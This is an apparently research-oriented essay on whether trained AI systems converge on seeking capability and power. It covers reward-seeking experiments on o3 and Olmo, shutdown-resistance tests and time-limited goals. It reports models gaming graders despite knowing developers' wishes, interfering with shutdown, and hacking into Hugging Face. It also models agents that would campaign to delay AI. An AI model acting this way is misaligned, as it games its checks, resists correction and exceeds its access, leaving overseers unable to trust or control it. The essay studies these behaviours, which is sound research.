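The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept its promise, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well. In some cases the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that its developers wanted something else, but did what the grader rewarded anyway. This counts against the view that moral understanding is enough to make a model behave well. However, breaking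 a promise in a programming exercise is far from disempowering humanity, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model.

In a further experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training in one kind of cheating may therefore produce a more general tendency to pursue what graders reward.

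It is not clear how common this is. Meinke, who worked on the study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks. The o3 and Olmo runs may differ in many ways, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The failed replication is still a good reason not to attribute reward-seeking to RL as such.

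The method also cannot show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which values approval as an end, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect another goal, perhaps by avoiding modification. Both get the same result on the test. Instrumental reward-seeking would be an example of convergence, since many different goals could give a system a reason to seek approval, while terminal reward-seeking would be one more final goal.

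How useful greater capability is to a terminal reward-seeker depends on exactly what it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of related goals that training might produce. One system might want a high reward for the current task, another might want strong reinforcement for each separate action, and a third might want people to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Better reasoning helps the first system until it reaches the maximum reward. The third has much more reason to develop abilities that would be useful later, because it wants developers to keep choosing it.

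### What varied training favours

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies scale up RL, because a model that can work out what a grader rewards will score well in many different environments. Most arguments of this kind have so far been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework is meant to give researchers common measurements for comparing and testing such arguments.

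A calculation much cruder than the framework itself illustrates how varied training could favour a strategy like reward-seeking. Suppose a model can use a general strategy that works in every environment or local tricks that each work in only one. Each round of training increases the general strategy's weight by 1 per cent, and increases a trick's weight by 2 per cent only if the round takes place in that trick's environment. Each trick starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy.

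After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the general strategy's weight has grown about 21,000-fold and the trick's about 400 million-fold, so the trick ends far ahead. If the same 1,000 rounds are split equally among ten environments, each trick gets only 100 rounds and grows about sevenfold, while the general strategy still grows 21,000-fold. It ends with nearly three times the weight of any one trick, although it started far behind and helps less in each round.

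*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A model that is less likely to reason about reward at the start needs more varied training before such reasoning takes over, but enough variety can compensate for a very low starting probability. When starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where this reasoning takes over and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. The essay presents the link between variety and reward-seeking in real systems as a hypothesis.

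Selection by training resembles instrumental convergence, because strategies that help with many tasks tend to spread. The system need not work out that a strategy is useful, since training has already selected it. For the same reason, we should expect trained systems to have general skills, such as gathering information and checking their work, and perhaps some attachment to those skills.

But training can select only for what affects the reward. It doesn't favour a plan to acquire computing power if the benefits come after the reward has been settled, however many final goals the plan would serve. Redwood Research argues that goals like reward-seeking are plausible results of training partly because they don't require instrumental reasoning that contributes nothing to the system's success. A system whose goal is a high score only has to work out what will score well. One whose goal is to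 cover a desert with statues must also work out that a high score now will help it build statues later, and it gets no extra reward for that step. If the extra reasoning makes a goal less likely to emerge, training may favour goals that give systems relatively little reason to build up capability over the long term.

### Planned, imitated or rewarded

Some experiments test directly for behaviour on Omohundro's list of drives. In tests of resistance to shutdown, some language models have interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. Critics object that the instructions were unclear, and that a model told both to complete its work and to permit a shutdown may simply have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Clearer instructions make the interference much rarer, and the dispute is partly about how to interpret the remaining cases.

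Even a model that interferes with shutdown despite clear instructions may be imitating what it has read rather than protecting a goal. Language models trained only to predict text already tend to give answers that favour self-preservation when researchers question them, and larger models do so more. Human writing is full of people and fictional robots who want to survive. Training on human feedback can strengthen these answers, but a model can play a robot that wants to live without wanting to live itself. Interference might also be a habit that training rewarded directly. A model that has earned thousands of rewards by getting past error messages and missing files may treat an off switch as another obstacle.

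A better test would vary whether the means helps. Researchers could offer a model extra computing power on some tasks where it would improve the result and on others where it would make no difference. A model that treats the power as a means should take it only for the first kind of task. A model that takes it every time has probably acquired a habit of taking it or a final goal of having it. Højmark and colleagues applied the same logic to beliefs about graders.

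Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had rewarded them for breaking into Hugging Face during training, so Meinke argues that they did it to get a high reward. If that is right, the models sought access to someone else's computers as a means to a score, the kind of step Omohundro predicted. But training may well have rewarded more general habits, such as looking for a way round any restriction, so the incident doesn't show how much the models planned.

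Experiments like these can establish how often a behaviour appears in a particular system under particular conditions. Højmark and colleagues ran about 300 trials for each rate in the promise test, which is enough to be confident that the late version of o3 behaves very differently from the early one. But all 300 trials of a version test the same trained system, so they are evidence only about that system's goals. Brown and Young's hundred-odd pipelines sample many more training histories, but only ones that researchers chose to build. To find out whether capability gains serve most possible goals, researchers would have to test systems with goals from the whole range, including the agent that only wants to send its wheels a certain sequence of commands. Companies have little reason to train systems like that.

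## Goals that place no value on what follows advanced AI

Companies train many AI systems on tasks that end within minutes or hours, and a system trained that way may end up with a goal that concerns only results within a similarly short period. This leaves little time for greater capability to improve those results.

A time-limited goal places no value on anything after a certain date or event. Here the event is the arrival of advanced AI, meaning systems that outperform the best people at almost everything. An agent may have a task with an earlier deadline, such as printing the programmes for a concert next Friday. It may care only about its own short life, as a program due to be deleted at midnight might. Or it may value each year of the world before advanced AI and nothing later. For example, a naturalist might want rivers to run wild for as long as people are in charge, and have no view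 about what happens to them afterwards.

If advanced AI arrives after $T$ years, and year $t$ is worth $v_t$ to the agent, a goal like the naturalist's has the utility function

$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t$$

The sum includes nothing after year $T$, but it still depends on $T$. If the yearly values are positive, each year of delay increases the sum. If they are negative, as they might be for an agent that wants to minimise the suffering that occurs before advanced AI, the agent would prefer AI to come sooner.

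Someone who dreads the world after advanced AI has a different kind of goal, because they give that world negative value rather than none. Both this person and the naturalist might want to delay AI. But suppose a treaty would make the later world much less bad without changing when AI arrives. The first person would give up a good deal for that treaty, which would do nothing for the naturalist's goal. Greater capability after AI arrives could also help the first person repair the damage, while the naturalist would have no use for it.

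### Ten days left

Suppose an agent has ten days left and cares only about how much work it finishes in that time. It can start at once, or spend two days improving itself and work faster for the other eight. If the improvement makes it 20 per cent faster, it finishes the equivalent of 9.6 days' work at the old rate, so it should have started at once. If the improvement makes it 30 per cent faster, it finishes the equivalent of 10.4 days' work, which is more than it would have finished without improving.

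Let $D$ be the number of days left, $c$ the number of days the improvement takes, and $g$ the proportional rise in the agent's rate of work. The improvement is worth making if

$$(D-c)(1+g)>D,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad g>\frac{c}{D-c}$$

An agent that spends two of its ten days on improvement must become 25 per cent more productive to break even, compared with about 2 per cent if it has a hundred days. Improvement can therefore still be worthwhile under a deadline, but it has to produce a larger gain.

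A distant deadline may have no visible effect for a long time. Suppose the agent could repeat the 30 per cent improvement as often as it liked, at two days each time. It would do so whenever it had more than about 8.7 days left. With ten days, it would improve itself once. With a hundred, it would do so 46 times and leave all its work for the last eight days. For the first 92 days, nobody could tell it from an agent with no deadline, although real improvements would probably run out much sooner.

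Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. He writes that it would be irrational for Sia to enhance its mind or hoard resources, since this would only keep you waiting. That depends on how long the enhancement takes. If the trip takes 20 minutes and Sia can learn to travel 20 per cent faster, it saves 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so any lesson shorter than that gets you the milk sooner. Looking at a map might be quick enough, but redesigning its own mind almost certainly wouldn't be. Gallow offers the example only to show that some desires count against self-improvement, and he accepts that it doesn't undermine a claim about what is likely.

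### Discounting is not a deadline

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". He also argues that agents will seek better technology, but one of his exceptions is a singleton that heavily discounts the future, even if its goal has no deadline.

To see how heavy the discounting would have to be, suppose an agent can give up its first day's work to raise its output on every later day by a proportion $g$. It has no deadline, but each day counts for only $\gamma$ times as much as the day before. The investment is worth making if

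$$\frac{\gamma(1+g)}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad g>\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

| Daily discount factor | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 900% |

When the discount factor is 0, an agent values only the next reward, so no later gain can justify giving up any of it. Turner and colleagues consider such an agent at a fork where each branch begins with a single state. If the rewards for all states come from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to take either branch, however many states it could reach later along each one. It therefore lacks the tendency to keep options open that they prove for patient agents.

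An agent that discounts the future less extremely would still keep expanding. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light prevents its resources from growing nearly as fast as their value shrinks. He argues that this would not make the agent eventually stop expanding. Resources acquired in the distant future are worth almost nothing to it today, but it also gives almost no weight today to what it would have to give up to acquire them.

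Suppose a space probe costs 1 unit to launch and brings in 3 units a year later, and the agent's discount factor is 0.9 a year. At the time of launch, the benefit is worth 2.7 units. If the launch is a century away, discounting shrinks both the cost and the benefit by a factor of about 38,000, so the benefit is still 2.7 times the cost.

This reply doesn't work for an agent with a deadline. If the agent launches the probe in the last year that counts, it gives up the 1 unit before the deadline but receives the 3 units after it. Such an agent therefore eventually stops investing, even if it was perfectly patient until then.

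### When progress brings the end closer

Although the ten-day agent can't change its deadline by improving itself, general progress in AI can change when advanced AI arrives. Suppose each year before advanced AI is worth 1 unit under some goal, and advanced AI is 20 years away. The total is 20 units. If faster progress raised the value of each year to 1.1 units, perhaps through better medicine or cheaper energy, but brought advanced AI in 15 years, the total would fall to 16.5 units.

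If progress shortens the period from $T$ years to $T'$ and raises the value of each year by a proportion $g$, the goal benefits if

$$(1+g)\,T'>T,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad g>\frac{T-T'}{T'}$$

If advanced AI arrives five years early, leaving 15 years instead of 20, each remaining year must be worth at least a third more to make up for the loss. If each year is worth only 10 per cent more, the goal still benefits as long as AI arrives less than about 1.8 years early.

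In both illustrations, a gain that uses up a share $s$ of the time that counts is worthwhile only if it raises the value of the remaining time by a proportion greater than $s/(1-s)$. The ten-day agent loses a fifth of its time, so it needs an improvement of more than 25 per cent. Under the 20-year goal, a quarter of the time is lost, so the improvement must be more than a third.

A goal with a fixed end date can benefit from the same progress. An agent that cares only about the next ten years gets 11 units instead of 10, because advanced AI arrives after its deadline either way. Progress works against a goal in this way only if it makes the event that ends the goal happen sooner.

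An agent that values only the years before advanced AI may want more capability for itself and less for everyone else. Suppose it has 20 years and produces one unit a year, but can spend the first year learning to produce 1.3. It would then produce 24.7 units in the remaining 19 years, instead of 20 in total. It would also have a stronger reason to delay AI, since each extra year would be worth 1.3 units instead of one. If two years of campaigning would delay AI by three, it should campaign. Like the handloom weavers, it has good reason to oppose a technology that makes the world more productive, but unlike them, it is not worried about how it will live afterwards.

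An agent's own gains in capability are harder to separate from the world's if other people can copy them. An improvement that spreads to every AI laboratory might bring advanced AI forward so much that the agent loses more than it gains. If the agent is itself an AI system whose next upgrade would make it the first advanced AI, its own gain is also the world's, and the upgrade would end the period it cares about. Such an agent does best to stay just below the threshold for advanced AI.

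### How long it takes to use power

In an essay written after *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes the conditions under which an AI system would seek power in ways its developers didn't intend. One is that the system must care about results far enough ahead that it has time to get the power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with stolen computing power, but it might not have time to steal it. He expects that acquiring large amounts of power will usually take a good deal of patience. When he discusses dangerous agents, he generally means ones that care about results more than a month ahead.

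The time an agent needs depends on how fast it can act, so no fixed number of days separates safe goals from dangerous ones. In ten minutes, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could do about as much thinking as a person could do in a week. Outside events may still limit it, since a factory takes time to build however fast its owner thinks. But as systems become faster, even goals with short deadlines should give them reason to acquire things that would once have taken too long to get.

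Carlsmith also mentions an exotic exception. A system that cares only about the near future might help another AI gain power because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will soon get a reward for helping. He doesn't consider such cases central.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* applies the same limit to Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", pointing out that a robot with this goal needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. Until then it has a reason to avoid being switched off, but that reason lasts a few minutes and would justify very little preparation.

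### Early payoffs, uncertain deadlines and trade

Defenders of convergence can reply that many gains bring benefits quickly. The ten-day agent benefits from any improvement that takes no time, however small. A better tool on the first morning helps with any goal that still needs work. The same is true of general progress. If faster progress immediately doubled the value of each year, 15 years would be worth 30 units, and even someone with no interest in the world after advanced AI should welcome the faster progress.

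Deadlines are also rarely certain. Suppose the ten-day agent thinks there is one chance in ten that somebody will extend its deadline to 100 days. If it starts work at once, it expects to finish 19 days' worth on average. If it first spends two days on the 20 per cent improvement, it expects

$$0.9\times 9.6+0.1\times 117.6=20.4$$

The improvement is now worth making, mainly because the period might be much longer. The deadline will probably hold, though, and the agent will then have done worse by making the improvement. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment and is ten days away on average, the break-even point drops only from 25 per cent to about 22 per cent.

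An agent might also doubt that an advance would make advanced AI arrive sooner. In the second illustration, the total value is 22 units if the advance raises the yearly value without changing the arrival date, and 16.5 units if it makes advanced AI arrive after 15 years. The agent should welcome the advance if it thinks the chance of the earlier date is below about 36 per cent.

These replies restore much of the case for capability gains that arrive before advanced AI. They don't restore it for the gains that advanced AI itself would bring, which include most of the technology in Bostrom's boldest claims. For example, von Neumann probes launched after advanced AI arrives can't serve a goal that places no value on anything after that point.

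Trade can partly solve this problem. Suppose the naturalist owns land that will be valuable only after advanced AI arrives. She can sell it today to someone who cares about that period and spend the money on rivers now. Similarly, an agent can benefit from a gain that comes too late to serve its goal directly if it can promise that gain to someone else in advance. The buyer must care about the later world and trust the deal, so a machine that nobody expects to keep its word may not find one.

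### How common are such goals?

Under Gallow's measure, goals that place no value on what follows advanced AI have probability zero. Such a goal must give the same value to all worlds that are identical until advanced AI arrives, however they differ afterwards. Gallow draws each world's value independently from a continuous distribution, so the chance that any two are exactly equal is zero.

Even approximate indifference is extremely rare if the draws are also uniform between 0 and 1. With ten possible worlds after advanced AI, the chance that all ten values lie within 0.1 of one another is about nine in a billion. Anyone who adopts this measure can ignore goals of this kind, but only because agents under this measure care about the later world as much as the earlier one.

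Tarsney's conditions exclude only complete indifference among all outcomes, so they allow time-limited goals a probability above zero, but permutation symmetry limits how high it can be. Suppose there are two possible histories before advanced AI and three possible worlds after it, making six outcomes. A time-limited goal that prefers one history gives a high value to the three outcomes that begin with it and a low value to the other three. By symmetry, every other choice of three high-value outcomes must be equally likely. Only two of the 20 possible choices group the outcomes by early history, so the total probability of time-limited goals can be no more than a tenth. With ten possible later worlds, the limit falls to about one in 92,000.

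Weighting goals by simplicity can give much more weight to goals without a deadline, because a deadline takes extra bits to describe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions for a similar reason. Its example is that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

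But there are many possible deadlines. Picking one day out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so each dated version of a goal has 1/1,024 of the weight of the version without a deadline. All the dated versions together have as much weight as the undated one, before counting the bits needed to say that nothing after the deadline matters. If that takes five more bits, the dated versions together have 1/32 of the undated goal's weight, which is small but far from negligible.

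A goal that places no value on anything after advanced AI arrives may be much less common than one that places no value on anything after a certain date, because describing advanced AI takes far more than ten bits in most languages. But in a neural network that has already learned the concept from human writing, referring to it might take very few bits.

### What training and human life favour

How common time-limited goals are among trained systems depends on what companies train them to do. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for systems that plan over an unlimited future. He remarks that people don't typically want an AI that tries to make them as much money as possible over all time. Many useful tasks are short, including some that help keep other systems safe, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in code. Others take longer, such as managing a pension or helping a company grow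 for five years.

Training for short tasks doesn't guarantee goals with short horizons. Carlsmith notes that a system trained to be harmless might come to interpret this as minimising harm even in the distant future, though its designers never intended it to. There is some evidence that learned skills can extend beyond the length of the training tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites networks that learned to solve certain algorithmic problems and then solved longer versions than any they had seen in training. Goals might extend in the same way, although a system trained only on ten-minute tasks has had no reward for caring about what happens after they end.

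Human goals are often limited in time too. Someone with a few weeks to live may want only to finish a book and see old friends. Others want to practise a craft while people still do it by hand, and might lose interest once machines do it better. But most people also care about children, friends or causes that may outlast these projects, so a person can have several time-limited goals without having a time-limited utility function.

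Economists measure how people weigh the future by offering them a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The choices often fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum $x$ after a delay $d$ is worth

$$\frac{x}{1+kd}$$

A higher $k$ means more impatience, and the sum loses half its value when the delay reaches $1/k$. The curve falls quickly at first and then slowly, and it never reaches zero. If $k$ is 0.01 a day, a sum delayed by 100 days keeps half its value, and one delayed by 1,000 days keeps about 9 per cent. An exponential curve that also halves in 100 days leaves only about 0.1 per cent after 1,000.

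### How language models weigh time

Researchers have given language models the same kind of choice, with conflicting results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) offered models sums of up to $1,000 with delays from one month to 50 years, and every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of a human comparison group, with the rate $k$ below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. If $k$ is measured per day, a sum would lose half its value after more than 200 days for the models and after about 77 days for people.

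The models and tests differed, so these results don't establish a trend towards patience. A single rate may also describe many models poorly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that one small model became less patient when it wrote out its reasoning, while a somewhat larger one became more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the expected pattern of being more likely to wait when the reward for waiting was bigger or the delay was shorter.

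*Utility Engineering* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that GPT-4o and other large models place considerable weight on future value. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and the fit was generally better for larger models. The shape of the curve is some evidence against a sharp cut-off, but it doesn't determine how much weight remains. With a discount parameter $k$ of 1 a day, for example, a hyperbolic curve leaves only about 0.1 per cent of a sum's value after 1,000 days. The main analysis also left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

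Choices about money are weak evidence about final goals, since money is useful mainly for what it buys. *EconEvals* (2025) inferred an annual interest rate from each model's choices over periods of up to five years, but the model was choosing on behalf of a user. A model could give patient financial advice without caring about the future, just as a human adviser can recommend a pension to a client who will outlive them.

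Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could act on an explicit deadline. They gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the sum that would arrive in time 95 to 100 per cent of the time. These models could ignore a payoff up to 25 times as large because it came too late. An agent with a time-limited goal would have to treat anything that advanced AI made possible in the same way. But the deadline came from the prompt, so the test measures how well models follow a time limit, not whether training has given them one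 of their own.
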